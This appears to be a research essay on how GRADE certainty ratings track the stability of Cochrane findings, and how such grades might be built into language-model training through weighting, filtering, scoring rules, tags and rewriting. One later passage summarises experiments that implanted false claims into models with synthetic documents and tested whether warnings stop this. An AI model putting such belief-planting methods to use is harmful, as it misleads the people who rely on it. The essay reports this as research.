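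A low GRADE rating implies that an estimate could be some way off, but not that it is too large. The rating combines flaws that inflate results with imprecision, which can throw an estimate off in either direction. As an example of inflation, Djulbegovic and colleagues cite earlier research in which trials without double-blinding exaggerated effects by 13%.

The team's next study, *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (2024), examined this directly. It covered 150 Cochrane reviews of randomised trials and measured how far each estimate moved after an update, and whether it kept its direction and statistical significance. The intervals in the table are calculated from the study's counts using a standard formula (Wilson's).

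| Original certainty | Reviews | Direction and significance held | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% | 78–98% |
| Moderate | 45 | 75.6% | 61–86% |
| Low | 48 | 64.6% | 50–77% |
| Very low | 28 | 75.0% | 57–87% |

High-certainty findings changed less than the rest. Only two of the 29 changed direction or significance, and the median estimate moved by a factor of 1.06, compared with 1.12 to 1.33 for the lower grades.

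Findings graded very low held up about as often as those graded moderate, and more often than those graded low. The samples are small, so this could be chance. If three more of the 28 very low findings had changed, that group would have held up only about as often as the low group. The study can't show whether the three lower grades differ in how well their findings last.

Grouping cases by the number of limitations reviewers had recorded gave a clearer pattern. Where reviewers had recorded none, 93.2% of findings kept their direction and significance. A single limitation cut that share to 74.5%, a second to 68.2% and a third to 61.5%. Most of the drop comes with the first limitation. The reviewers' list of limitations may therefore be more informative than the grade they derive from it, although the groups are again small.

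### Why the same reviews also show a steady decline

A conference abstract by Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, *What is the probability that higher vs lower quality of evidence represents...*, reports a different pattern in 150 pairs of Cochrane meta-analyses. They counted an estimate as potentially "true" if the odds ratios before and after the update agreed to within 10%. The probability of this fell by about 20 percentage points with each step down in grade, which would put high and very low certainty about 60 points apart, compared with 18 in the table.

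The difference probably comes from what each analysis counts as a change. Evidence graded very low often has such a wide confidence interval that it shows no significant effect in either direction. For example, the pooled antibiotics trials gave a non-significant relative risk of 0.75. If one more small trial moved the estimate to 0.9, the result would still be non-significant and in the same direction, so it would be unchanged by the 2024 study's definition but changed under a 10% margin.

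The vitamin D reviews show the opposite problem. The odds ratio stayed well within a 10% margin between the 2021 and 2025 versions, but the result was no longer statistically significant. The 2024 method would record a change, even though a reader who remembered the old odds ratio would be almost exactly right.

The 10% margin is the more useful test for a model meant to learn how well a treatment works. The steady decline is still somewhat uncertain, because the line has only one point for each grade. With a stricter 5% margin, Djulbegovic and colleagues found the line less clear, though 53% of high-certainty estimates still passed, compared with 25% of the others.

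Precision may also account for part of the decline. Estimates with wide confidence intervals, which raters mark down, tend to change more because they rest on less data. A grade based only on the amount of data would therefore predict stability to some extent. Researchers would have to compare GRADE's predictions with those from the confidence interval alone to find out whether the rest of GRADE adds anything.

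### Stability is only a stand-in for truth

All these studies use stability because they can measure it and have nothing better. Gartlehner and colleagues describe the true effect as the one an infinitely large study would find, and they acknowledge that researchers can rarely determine it. Djulbegovic and colleagues go further in their conference abstract and treat a stable estimate as a sign of a true one.

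An estimate can be stable and wrong if the new trials share the faults of the old ones. Most antidepressant trials with disappointing results, for example, went unpublished. A meta-analysis of the published trials would have exaggerated the benefit, and adding more trials selected in the same way would have kept the estimate steady. Reviewers using GRADE might rightly rate such evidence as less certain because of publication bias, but a stability test would then count the low grade as a mistake.

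A correct estimate can also become outdated. The COVID-19 antibody trials measured a real benefit against earlier variants, but their results became largely irrelevant once omicron spread.

Updates are also a fairly weak test, because the new estimate includes most of the old data. In the Djulbegovic sample from 2022, the original reviews contained 1,814 trials and the updates 2,403, so about three-quarters of the trials in the updates were probably already in the originals. Seventy-one of the updates added a single trial. The team found similar results however many trials an update added, but a large independent trial would test an old estimate more severely than a new average that includes the old data.

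The tests also don't match what raters now do. Raters usually assess a claim that the effect lies on one side of a threshold, so an estimate could move by 30% without overturning the claim if it stayed on that side. The test by Gartlehner and colleagues was fair to the US version of GRADE they used, because that version defines its grades partly by how likely findings are to remain stable. A test of current GRADE would have to record the threshold behind each rating and check whether later estimates crossed it.

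### How far raters agree

A grade can't predict much if it depends on who assigned it. Researchers measure agreement between raters on scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. They use several statistics, which are not strictly comparable. In the study of 160 documents, agreement was 0.56 (interval 0.40 to 0.68), which the researchers call moderate.

Raters agree more when they use GRADE than when they rely on intuition. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) asked 10 students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group, which developed the system, to rate the evidence for 16 outcomes by overall impression and then with GRADE. Agreement between two raters rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members. Since the students using GRADE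 agreed nearly as much as the members did, most of the gain seems to come from the procedure and some training in it.

Reliability also rose with more raters, reaching 0.84 for the students and 0.79 for the members when there were four. It did not improve when pairs discussed the evidence and submitted a joint rating. A developer who wanted reliable labels would therefore do better to collect several independent ratings than to ask a pair of experts to agree on one.

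Some parts of the rating are much harder to reproduce than others. *Applying the GRADE tool in systematic reviews* (Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues) reports agreement of 0.84 on whether studies were consistent, 0.18 on whether the estimate was precise, and about 0.44 overall. Agreement on precision may be low because raters must first choose a threshold, and two careful people can choose different ones.

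*Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence*, by Berkman, Lohr and colleagues, found that raters disagree more when the evidence is complicated. A more recent study by Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), *Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development, and Evaluation and Confidence in Network Meta-Analysis*, gave 13 assessors four network meta-analyses, which compare several treatments at once, including pairs that no trial has compared directly. When the assessors used GRADE, their agreement with each other ranged from 0.49 to 0.70, about the same as in the older studies of simpler evidence. They also used CINeMA, a rival system designed for networks. The two systems' ratings matched perfectly on one small network, but agreement was only 0.42 on the largest and most complex one. A label for evidence like that would depend on which system was used as well as who applied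 it.

Raters also disagree in ordinary reviews. In *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, a review of existing reviews, one researcher graded evidence alongside three colleagues in turn. Agreement was perfect with one, 0.75 with another and 0.5 with the third. Software that rates evidence should be judged against levels of human agreement like these, because human raters don't provide a single correct answer for it to match.

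### What probability can a grade stand for?

The probability that a finding will last depends on what has to stay the same. A high-certainty finding from a Cochrane review of randomised trials has a 93% chance of keeping its direction and significance at the next update. For the three lower grades together, the figure is 71% (86 out of 121). On that measure the data support only two levels, and a developer who assigned separate probabilities to moderate, low and very low certainty would be adding detail that the study did not find. The chance that the size of the effect will hold to within 10% seems to fall with each lower grade, but the support for this is weaker.

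The expectations in the survey would make poor training targets. Respondents put the chance that a finding graded very low certainty would last at 33% or less, but more than half of such findings lasted in the two studies that measured it. However, one study's sample favoured early evidence that later fared well, and the other study counted many uninformative results as unchanged. A developer who read "very low certainty" as "probably false" would make a mistake that GRADE's definitions warn against. Outright reversals were also rare in the 2022 study, where the effect changed direction in six of the 192 pairs of reviews with usable estimates.

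These figures can't safely be applied outside randomised trials. Cochrane reviews include few observational studies, so the tests provide almost no evidence about GRADE's sharpest distinction, between trials and observational studies. Djulbegovic and colleagues suggest that the grades may work better for that distinction. They cite hormone replacement therapy, which observational studies credited with cutting heart attacks by 40% to 50% until a large randomised trial found the opposite. One case isn't enough to estimate a probability, though, and for most claims about diet or pollution there may never be a large trial to test the grade against.

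## How could a grade be turned into a training signal?

Reviewers grade individual claims, but a model trains on documents, and one document can make dozens of claims. A developer who wants to use the odds from the Cochrane updates in training has to deal with this mismatch first.

Suppose a web page for parents says that low-dose antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections, that cranberry juice prevents them too, and that neither has side effects. Each grade covers one outcome of one treatment, so this page needs four grades, and reviewers may not have produced all of them. If the developer gave the whole page the lowest of the four, its well-supported claims would count for too little in training, while an average could be wrong for all four claims.

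### From documents to graded claims

The alternative is to grade the claims inside each document. Software would have to find the claims, match each one to a question that reviewers have graded, check whether the claim agrees with their answer, and judge how confidently the document states the claim.

Finding facts across a whole corpus is already practical. *Co-LMLM* (2026) prepares training text for a model that looks facts up as it writes. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the factual passages in a small set of documents and wrote a question and answer for each. The researchers then trained two smaller models on this set to annotate the full corpus in the same way. They mark each fact by its start and end positions in the original text, because a model that rewrites the whole document to add annotations can change the wording.

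A marked passage can still lose the words that qualify it. "Antibiotics prevent repeat infections" means something different after "some parents believe that". Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, measured how well software finds such words, using sentences that others had annotated from biomedical papers, encyclopedias and news. A word list found 94% of negations but only 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions, the phrases that say who made a claim. On smaller samples, a language model raised the share found from 62% to 79% for hedges and from 45% to 60% for attributions. Kwon's explanation is that English has a small, stable set of ways to say "not", while nobody can list every way of saying "I am not sure".

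Software should therefore get the direction of most claims right, but mistakes about direction do the most damage because they give a good grade to the opposite claim. Matching claims to graded questions is harder. The sentence "antibiotics prevent urinary infections" names no population, dose or comparison. It could refer to children, women with frequent infections or hospital patients with catheters, and each group needs its own evidence. A strict matching rule would leave most such sentences unlabeled, while a lenient one would give them grades based on evidence about other patients.

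Errors also accumulate across the four steps. If each step were right 90% of the time and the mistakes were independent, only about 66% of the labels would be right.

Even with a correct match, the developer still has to decide how to use the grade. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) distinguishes how strongly a text asserts a claim from the evidence that supports it. A page that says antibiotics "may reduce" repeat infections describes low-certainty evidence accurately, while a page that says they "prevent" them overstates it. If the developer penalised both pages because the evidence is weak, the model would learn less from an accurate sentence. A good training signal would reward wording that fits the grade. But the same paper cites earlier work in which ChatGPT had particular difficulty classifying hedged causal claims, the kind that matters most here.

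### Weighting

Suppose the labels are good enough to use. The ordinary training loss adds up, over every token in the corpus, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave that token. Weighting multiplies each term by a number w, which the developer sets for the document or the passage:

loss = −Σ w × log p(next token | preceding text)

A weight of 5 has roughly the same effect as showing the model the text five times.

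To see how far this goes, take one fixed context, such as a sentence that begins "In these children, long-term antibiotics", and suppose that only two continuations ever follow it. The well-supported claim follows in A documents, each with weight w, and its rival follows in B documents, each with weight 1. If the model gives the well-supported claim probability p, the loss at this point is

−[w × A × log p + B × log(1 − p)]

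Setting the derivative to zero gives the value of p with the lowest loss:

p = wA / (wA + B)

The model's best prediction is therefore the weighted share of documents that continue with the claim. If 300 documents state the well-supported claim and 9,000 state its rival, the unweighted share is 3%. A weight of 5 makes the 300 documents count as 1,500, which raises the share to only 14%. Equal shares require a weight of 30, and a 90% share requires 270.

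Such large weights have side effects. Weighting a whole document also increases the influence of its other claims, its phrasing and its mistakes. Weighting only marked passages avoids some of this, but depends on accurate marking. A model trained 30 times on the same 300 documents may also memorise their sentences without learning to use the claim elsewhere.

The formula also assumes that the same text precedes both claims. But the well-supported claim might appear mostly in journal abstracts and the competing claim mostly in forum posts. A model can then learn to make each claim in its usual setting, and its answer to a patient will depend partly on which setting the question resembles. Giving the abstracts extra weight may hardly change what the model predicts after an informally worded question.

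A more basic limitation is that lowering a claim's weight makes it harder for the model to recall but can't teach the model to express doubt. Suppose the weights give the claim a probability of 60%. A model that samples from its predictions will flatly state the claim six times in ten and the rival claim the other four. A model that always picks the most likely continuation will state the claim every time. Neither will write "probably", because the word appears in none of the documents.

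### Filtering, and the scores that developers use now

Filtering sets the weight of unwanted documents to zero. In the example, deleting 8,700 of the 9,000 rival documents gives the two claims equal shares without repeating any documents. But the filter has to be thorough. Removing two-thirds of the rival documents would leave 3,000 and raise the well-supported claim's share to only 9%. To reach 90%, the filter would have to remove 99.6% of them, leaving no more than 33.

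Developers already filter training data on a huge scale, mostly by criteria that have little to do with evidence. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) gives the instructions behind FineWeb-Edu, a widely used filter that scores web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A language model awards points for relevance to education, for introducing concepts from the school curriculum and for clear, consistent writing. A much smaller classifier learns to imitate these scores and rates the rest of the web. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) still uses the same instructions for other languages, adding only the name of the language.

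None of the criteria concerns whether a page is true or how well research supports it. The instructions focus on teaching at primary and grade-school level, so a simple, well-written page claiming that vitamin D prevents colds could outscore the meta-analysis that found little or no protection. The classifier can process at most 512 tokens at a time. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) scores longer texts in chunks and averages the results, but a developer can't use an average to judge any particular claim.

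The FineWeb-Edu score partly measures style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6% or 7% of the pages moved from rejection to acceptance. Educational value also has more than one dimension. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) scores pages on six, which together account for only about 23% of the variation in the FineWeb-Edu score.

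At least one large corpus has labels for correctness. In *Essential-Web v1.0*, Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) labelled 23.6 billion web documents in 12 categories, including a "technical correctness" scale with five levels from "technically flawed" to "exceptionally correct". The criteria include errors, precise definitions, clear explanations and command of the material, but not the kind of study that supports a claim. Both vitamin D reviews, the one that reported protection and the update that no longer did, could therefore earn a high rating.

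The label is also among the least reliable in the corpus. A large model labelled a sample, and a small model learned from that sample and labelled everything else. To check the large model, Hojel and colleagues compared its labels with those of two other language models, using an agreement score like those used for human raters. Agreement on technical correctness was about 0.5, the lowest of the 12 categories. The small model scored 0.75 on scientific documents, but this score can vary widely, partly because annotators may give two labels and one match counts as agreement. Six people checked some categories by hand, but not technical correctness. The only evidence that the label tracks correctness is therefore agreement between language models.

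Hojel and colleagues used the label to filter medical text. Their filter keeps academic and reference pages on medical science that contain some reasoning and rate as "highly" or "exceptionally" correct, and it drops news, forums and personal blogs. They continued training a 2.3-billion-parameter model on the filtered text, and it averaged 37.0% on five medical tests, against 37.2% for a model that continued training on general web text. Adding a classifier that favours text resembling instructions and explanations raised the average to 40.4%. Most of the benefit apparently came from that classifier, so these results only weakly support filtering by correctness.

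*AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) came closer to filtering by claim. Gemini 3 Flash counted the incorrect factual claims, the reasoning steps and the invalid reasoning steps in each document. An AI agent then searched for the best rule for selecting training documents. Rules that could use these counts lowered the loss on held-out text from 0.9518 to 0.9502 bits per byte. Rules that could use only a document's length and the variety of its wording reached 0.9504, so the counts added almost nothing. But this loss measures how well the model predicts text, including false text, so it would not show an improvement in what the model believes.

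Meng and colleagues also found that standard filters can do harm when the data has already been filtered. A 1.3-billion-parameter model had a loss of 0.706 on held-out text when its training data was selected at random, and 0.750 when a popular quality classifier selected it. The held-out text came from the same pool as the training data, which favours random selection, but the model trained on the classifier's selection also did slightly worse on 22 question-answering and reasoning tasks.

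The case for filtering is strongest where high-certainty evidence contradicts a claim that thousands of pages repeat. Weights would have to be extreme to offset that much repetition, and training on fewer copies of the misconception does the model little harm. But some of those pages should stay in, particularly those that describe the misconception and correct it. A filter that detects the claim but not the correction would remove them too.

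The case for filtering out claims is much weaker when the evidence for them is of low certainty. Many of these claims are true, most kept their direction and significance in the Cochrane updates, and patients will ask about them. Suppose a filter keeps only documents whose claims have at least moderate certainty. It would remove everything about a popular but poorly studied supplement, including the reviews that explain why the evidence is weak, because their conclusions also have low grades. When a patient asks about the supplement, the model might guess from what it knows about similar products, admit that it doesn't know, or accept the patient's account because it has never read anything different. A model that had read the reviews could describe the trials and their faults.

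Nobody seems to have tested this by training one model with the weakly supported medical claims and another without them. Until someone does, removing documents because their evidence is merely uncertain looks likely to do more harm than good.

### Training a model to state a probability

If a developer wants the model to express a particular degree of confidence, the training has to reward that degree. For example, the model might be asked whether a finding will keep its direction and significance at the next update. For findings below high certainty, the Cochrane updates suggest a probability of about 70%.

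One method is a soft target. Ordinary training treats one continuation as right and all others as wrong. With a soft target, the developer supplies a probability q for "yes" and 1 − q for "no", and the loss becomes

−[q × log p + (1 − q) × log(1 − p)]

This loss is lowest when p equals q. It has the same form as the weighted loss, with q in place of the weighted share, so weights could in principle reach the same result. In the earlier example, a weight of 70 would bring the well-supported claim to 70%. But the developer would have to count the documents on each side and set a new weight for every claim. A soft target doesn't require counting the documents.

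A soft target controls the chance that the model answers "yes", so a user who asks once still gets a plain "yes" or "no". To make the model write "70%", a developer can use post-training with a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. In the best-known example, the Brier score, the model states a probability r, and the penalty is the squared difference between r and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the finding holds and 0 if it doesn't.

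If 70% of such findings hold, a model that always outputs 70% has an average penalty of 0.21. The average penalty is 0.25 for an output of 50% and 0.30 for 100%, so the honest answer has the lowest penalty. If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, the average would be 0.42 for an output of 70% and only 0.30 for 100%, which would train the model to overclaim.

The outcomes could come from past updates. A model trained on the weaker findings from the 150 Cochrane reviews would move towards 71% without anyone specifying that number. But 150 reviews are very few for training, and the model might memorise them. The developer could instead choose a target for each grade and penalise the squared distance from it. This works with any number of claims, but the model learns the developer's target even if it is wrong.

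With either method, the probability applies only to the event in the question. The model would have to distinguish a 70% chance that a result will survive the next update from a 70% chance that the treatment works. It might also give the trained percentage when asked but still write a treatment plan as if the claim were certain. The tests for whether a model has learned something as fact would detect this, because they check how it uses a claim in related tasks.

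Words are usually more natural than percentages in a conversation with a patient. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt for an editing model, which receives a list of suitable phrases for each confidence level and an answer with a level attached to each sentence. It has to polish the answer without changing the confidence conveyed. A developer could attach GRADE levels in the same way. However, a model's confidence in its answer differs from the certainty of the evidence. A model can be quite sure that the trials of a treatment are poor, and it should say so firmly.

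### Writing the grade into the text

A source tag is the simplest way to show the model a grade. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) places each page's web address before its text and leaves the address out of the loss. Because the model never has to produce a tag of this kind, the tag can affect how the model predicts the text that follows but doesn't train it to state a grade. Web addresses have made training more efficient, but *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) found no clear benefit from using educational-quality scores as tags. If the developer put the grade after the claim and included it in the loss, the model would have to learn to predict it.

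Rewriting goes further by making the grade part of the sentence. GRADE already supplies the wording, which the table applies to the trials of antibiotics for children at risk of repeat urinary infections, using the three grades that different choices by reviewers would produce. For moderate certainty, the table uses "probably", as *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* does, instead of "likely".

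| Trials and claim | Certainty | Sentence for the training text |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with concealed allocation, any benefit | Moderate | Long-term antibiotics probably reduce repeat infections in these children. |
| The same trials, at least three fewer infections per 100 children | Low | Long-term antibiotics may prevent at least three repeat infections per 100 of these children. |
| All the trials, any benefit | Very low | It is very uncertain whether long-term antibiotics reduce repeat infections in these children. |

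All three sentences are defensible, but they would teach a model different things. A developer who rewrites text this way should include the threshold and which trials were chosen, or the sentences will seem to contradict each other.

*There is life beyond the statistical significance* reproduces Cochrane's suggested wording for the size of an effect, which ranges from "a large reduction" through "reduces slightly" to "little to no difference". Small slips in this wording can change the meaning considerably. The later article on urinary reflux left out the word "may" when it reported "little or no difference" from antibiotics. In the table that *Effects of Remote Patient Monitoring on Health Care Utilization* uses, that phrase without "may" means high certainty that there is no important effect. The article therefore turned a weakly supported benefit into a firm finding of no benefit.

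At very low certainty, the same table gives a single sentence for effects of every size, so the estimate is lost. A rewritten document should also keep the numbers and the reason for the grade. For the antibiotics, it could add that most of the trials reported their methods poorly.

A language model would have to do the rewriting, since no human team could produce enough text. But current models often change how certain a claim sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model compared the certainty of each sentence and its paraphrase, and its judgments matched the average human judgment better than a typical individual's did. Paraphrasing changed the stated certainty of 38% to 64% of the scientific sentences and 24% to 38% of the radiology sentences. When the models rewrote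 scientific findings as newspaper reports, the figure reached 75%.

Most of the models raised the certainty of claims about 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. One radiology report mentioned chronic lung disease as a possible explanation of an abnormality, and the paraphrase presented it as the cause. Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse for medical text. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. This is a serious problem for training data because developers may rewrite text that another model has already rewritten.

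Larger models were not consistently better at preserving certainty. Instructions helped somewhat. When Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing and preserve the level of certainty, the share of scientific paraphrases that changed the level of certainty fell from 51% to 40%. The instruction about certainty also made increases and decreases in certainty roughly balance. A corpus of such paraphrases would be less biased on average, but two in five of its sentences would still express the wrong degree of certainty.

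A developer could use GRADE's wording to catch such errors. Kwon's word lists missed many hedges because writers can hedge in any way they like. If the developer allows only GRADE's phrases, the list is complete, and a simple program can check whether each rewritten claim contains the phrase for its grade.

However, rewriting seems to work because the wording varies, and fixed phrases reduce that variety. The researchers who planted false claims about baking used tens of thousands of varied documents. A model that always sees a claim in the same sentence may learn little beyond that sentence. "May" also has many meanings in the rest of the training text, so the model needs some explanation that here it means low certainty.

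A reasonable compromise is to insert the graded sentence word for word and let the rewriting model vary everything around it. The program can confirm that the sentence is intact, but the rest of the document needs a separate check, because an article can correctly say that antibiotics "may reduce" infections and then, two paragraphs later, advise parents as if they certainly do.

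## Do models learn more from text marked as reliable?

A grade in the training text matters only if it changes what the model learns from the text beside it. A model could learn to predict the words "high certainty" without learning the claim that follows any more firmly than other claims. The clearest evidence that marks of reliability can affect learning comes from an experiment that used meaningless marks.

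### Learning to trust a random string

Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave famous people random aliases and wrote questions and answers that used only the aliases. If "xyz" stood for Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". They also wrote one-line definitions, each containing a tag, an alias and a name. The tag was one of two random six-character strings. Definitions with the first string, the reliable tag, always named the person who fitted the answers, while definitions with the second, the unreliable tag, always named someone who didn't.

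The researchers trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the definitions and the questions as separate documents. The model could learn what a tag meant only by comparing definitions in some documents with answers in others. The researchers then trained it on definitions of new aliases alone and tested it with questions about them. All the new definitions were correct, but the model answered more questions correctly when the definition had carried the reliable tag. It had learned to predict the text of both groups of definitions equally well, so the tag affected how much the model used a definition rather than how well it memorised the words.

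Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. Ordinary training on one set of data changed how the model learned from the next set, even though nobody had designed the training to do that. All the tests used toy data. The effect was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, each with new random strings. It also appeared in three other language models, a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles, and an image classifier.

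The researchers can't fully explain the effect. Their main hypothesis concerns gradients, the weight adjustments computed from each training example. After the first round of training, the gradients for a definition with the reliable tag were closer in direction to the gradients for the matching questions, so learning the definition also improved the answers. Training on small batches may encourage this alignment. The effect weakened with larger batches and almost disappeared when each update used nearly the whole dataset, but the model's general performance also fell.

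They also tested whether a simple classifier could identify, from the model's internal activity, which tag had introduced an alias. It failed with the standard word order. The tag had apparently changed how firmly the model learned a definition without leaving a trace the classifier could read. A model that learned from graded medical claims this way might rely less on the weak ones without being able to state their grades.

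### What limits the effect

The effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with size. Larger models have stored more information about the people in the definitions, which helps them detect when a definition doesn't fit the answers. This suggests that today's much larger models might show a stronger effect, although the largest model tested had only seven billion parameters.

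When the tag came after the name, the effect disappeared on direct questions about who an alias was and was weaker on the other questions. The model predicts text from left to right, so a tag at the end can't influence its prediction of the words before it. A developer who wants a grade to affect how firmly the model learns a claim should put the grade before the claim, and repeat it afterward if the model must also learn to state the grade.

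On one of the direct questions, the model did better with definitions that carried a tag it had never seen than with those that carried the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't know why, and the result reversed when they trained on all the data at once. The model may have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than it learned to trust the reliable one. If so, marking weak evidence would have more effect than marking strong evidence, and a model might learn ungraded text, which is most of any corpus, as firmly as the best-graded claims.

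The tags also had to be accurate. When each was right only half the time, the model did not distinguish between them, and the effect grew as their accuracy rose. Evidence grades would probably give a much weaker signal than the tags in the main experiment, which were right 100% and 0% of the time. In the Cochrane updates, high-certainty findings held up only 22 percentage points more often than lower-graded ones, the same gap as between tags that were right 61% and 39% of the time. Whether a finding survives an update is only a rough guide to how well it fits the rest of the training text, but the comparison suggests a model would have little reason to treat the grades very differently.

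In the main experiment, the definitions tagged as unreliable were always wrong at first, so the tag also marked them as false, which a low grade would not do. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model would learn four levels of trust or simply treat the lowest as "false".

A very accurate tag causes a different problem. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model learned wrong definitions tagged as reliable more firmly than right definitions tagged as unreliable, even though the questions in its training data contradicted the wrong definitions and supported the right ones. The tag's record had more influence than those questions, so the model was deferring to the tag as an authority. This could happen even if the developer had meant the tag to describe the evidence.

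### A tag has to predict something

Because the tags were random strings, the model must have responded to what they had predicted elsewhere in the data, not to their meaning. The words "high certainty" already have a meaning before any special training, but that may not help much. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested a similar case by skipping the first round of training and using "is" and "is not" as the tags. The model learned the "is" statements better when tested on who an alias was, but not when tested on that person's attributes, such as the country they lived in.

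A model would therefore learn to rely on a grade only if the graded claims agreed with its other training text. In medicine, that text is often wrong. If thousands of pages repeat a misconception and a few well-graded reviews contradict it, the claims tagged "high certainty" will be the ones that fit the corpus worst. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead models in this way, because so many documents seem to support them. A developer could add questions and answers that agree with the best-graded claims, which would serve the same purpose as the questions in the experiment, but the model would then be learning to rely on the developer's choice of answers.

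*Physics of Language Models* (2024), by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, reports a synthetic experiment on marked text. Fan and colleagues describe it as showing that a special token can help when it marks high-credibility data. But according to Krasheninnikov and colleagues, the marked documents were "useful" because other documents about the same subjects appeared often, and the mark made the model better at answering questions about them. Usefulness in this sense measures repetition, so a popular misconception on the open web would rate highly.

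### Labels that say a document is false

Slocum and colleagues tested whether models respond to reliability marks written in plain language. They made several versions of the synthetic documents they had used to plant false claims. One attributed everything to well-known, credible people and institutions, another used believable fictional ones, and a third removed all affiliations. The model learned the false claims about equally well from each. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief on some tests, but this changed much more of the text than swapping names did.

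The experiment shows that models can learn a claim without a prestigious source if enough documents repeat it. But each model trained on only one of these versions, so the experiment doesn't show which claim a model would learn if a credible source and a dubious one disagreed.

The team then put a warning at the top of every document, saying that it was synthetic and had been added to the training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts. The warnings reduced the model's belief in blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on its belief in plausible ones. When the team asked the model directly whether such documents were trustworthy, it easily identified them as false. During training, it either didn't use this ability or learned the claims anyway.

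This is the strongest evidence against simply attaching GRADE labels to existing text. "Very low certainty" is a much milder warning than "this is false", and most weakly supported medical claims are plausible. Unlike with Krasheninnikov's tags, however, the model had no earlier data in which documents with the warning turned out to be wrong. Nobody knows whether such data would make a written warning work on plausible claims.

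Slocum and colleagues did stop the model from learning false claims by training it on conversations in which it had instructions to pretend that the claims were true. Once they removed the instructions, the model no longer held the claims. They suggest that it learned the false material as part of a role, without changing its ordinary beliefs. The same instruction at the top of a document reduced belief but did not always prevent it.

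### Web addresses and quality scores

Developers have tagged real pretraining text, mostly to make training more efficient. Gao and colleagues put the source's web address before each document for the first 90% of training and used untagged text for the rest. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for one trained without addresses. The untagged model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average, so the addresses cut the data needed by a third.

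One of the ten tests, TruthfulQA, checks whether models repeat common misconceptions. Adding web addresses to the training text raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%, but training on more untagged data or using a quality filter each raised it to 37.8%. Most of the gain could therefore come from better training in general, rather than from learning which sites to believe. After testing scrambled addresses and topic labels, Gao and colleagues concluded that tags help mainly by grouping documents from the same source, so a tag, like the random strings, didn't need a readable meaning.

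The addresses also let users steer the finished model. It scored 60.9% on a test of common-sense questions when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The model had learned what text from each kind of site tends to be like. That could be useful in medicine, but it doesn't tell us what the model will output when the prompt gives no address.

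Fan and colleagues directly compared two kinds of tag, a document's web address and its educational-quality score from FineWeb-Edu. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, with a tag on 90% of the documents. The table gives each model's average score on nine tests when the prompts had no tag.

| Tag in training | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
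| None | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Web address | 46.9% | 47.8% |
| Quality score | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Web address and quality score | 45.8% | 46.1% |

Addresses helped only when the prompt included worked examples. With examples, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match the untagged one. Quality scores didn't help with or without examples, and adding them to the addresses removed the gain. Fan and colleagues suspect that the two tags conflicted, because the groups a model infers from addresses may differ from the groups defined by the scores. They also tried Gao's method and found no improvement over ordinary training, possibly because they used different data, models and test software.

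The scores in the table don't rate evidence, so these results don't show that grading text is pointless. The training text also came from a corpus that had already excluded low-scoring pages, so the tags varied little. Telling the finished model that it was continuing a page with a score of 5 raised its average only from 46.6% to 47.0%.

Developers have since used tags to train much larger models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes how the Chinese company StepFun trained a 196-billion-parameter model on 17.2 trillion tokens, with a line before each document giving details such as its type, language, subject area and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model also had to predict this line. StepFun cites earlier research to support tagging but doesn't compare the model with an untagged one. The company sorted its web pages into quality tiers, but it used the tiers to decide which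 pages to keep. The tag would help a model tell a paper from a web page but wouldn't help it judge the quality of a trial.

*MAPLE* (2026) comes closer to testing competing claims. It uses questions whose correct answer depends on the user's location, and trains models on news text with and without details of its origin. Training with those details gave a modest but consistent benefit beyond that of including them in the prompt. Most of the benefit probably came from the web address, which often reveals the country and the outlet. *MAPLE* suggests using the same method for publication dates, so that a model could learn who was president in different years. A date tag might also help a model separate the 2021 vitamin D review from its 2025 update, but it wouldn't show which of two reviews from the same year had the better evidence.

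The studies of web addresses and quality scores are therefore mainly about efficiency. They show that a model can use a tag to organise its training text, but they don't test whether it is more likely to learn a well-graded claim as fact than a badly graded one. The experiments with random strings and written warnings test this more directly.

### When tags do harm

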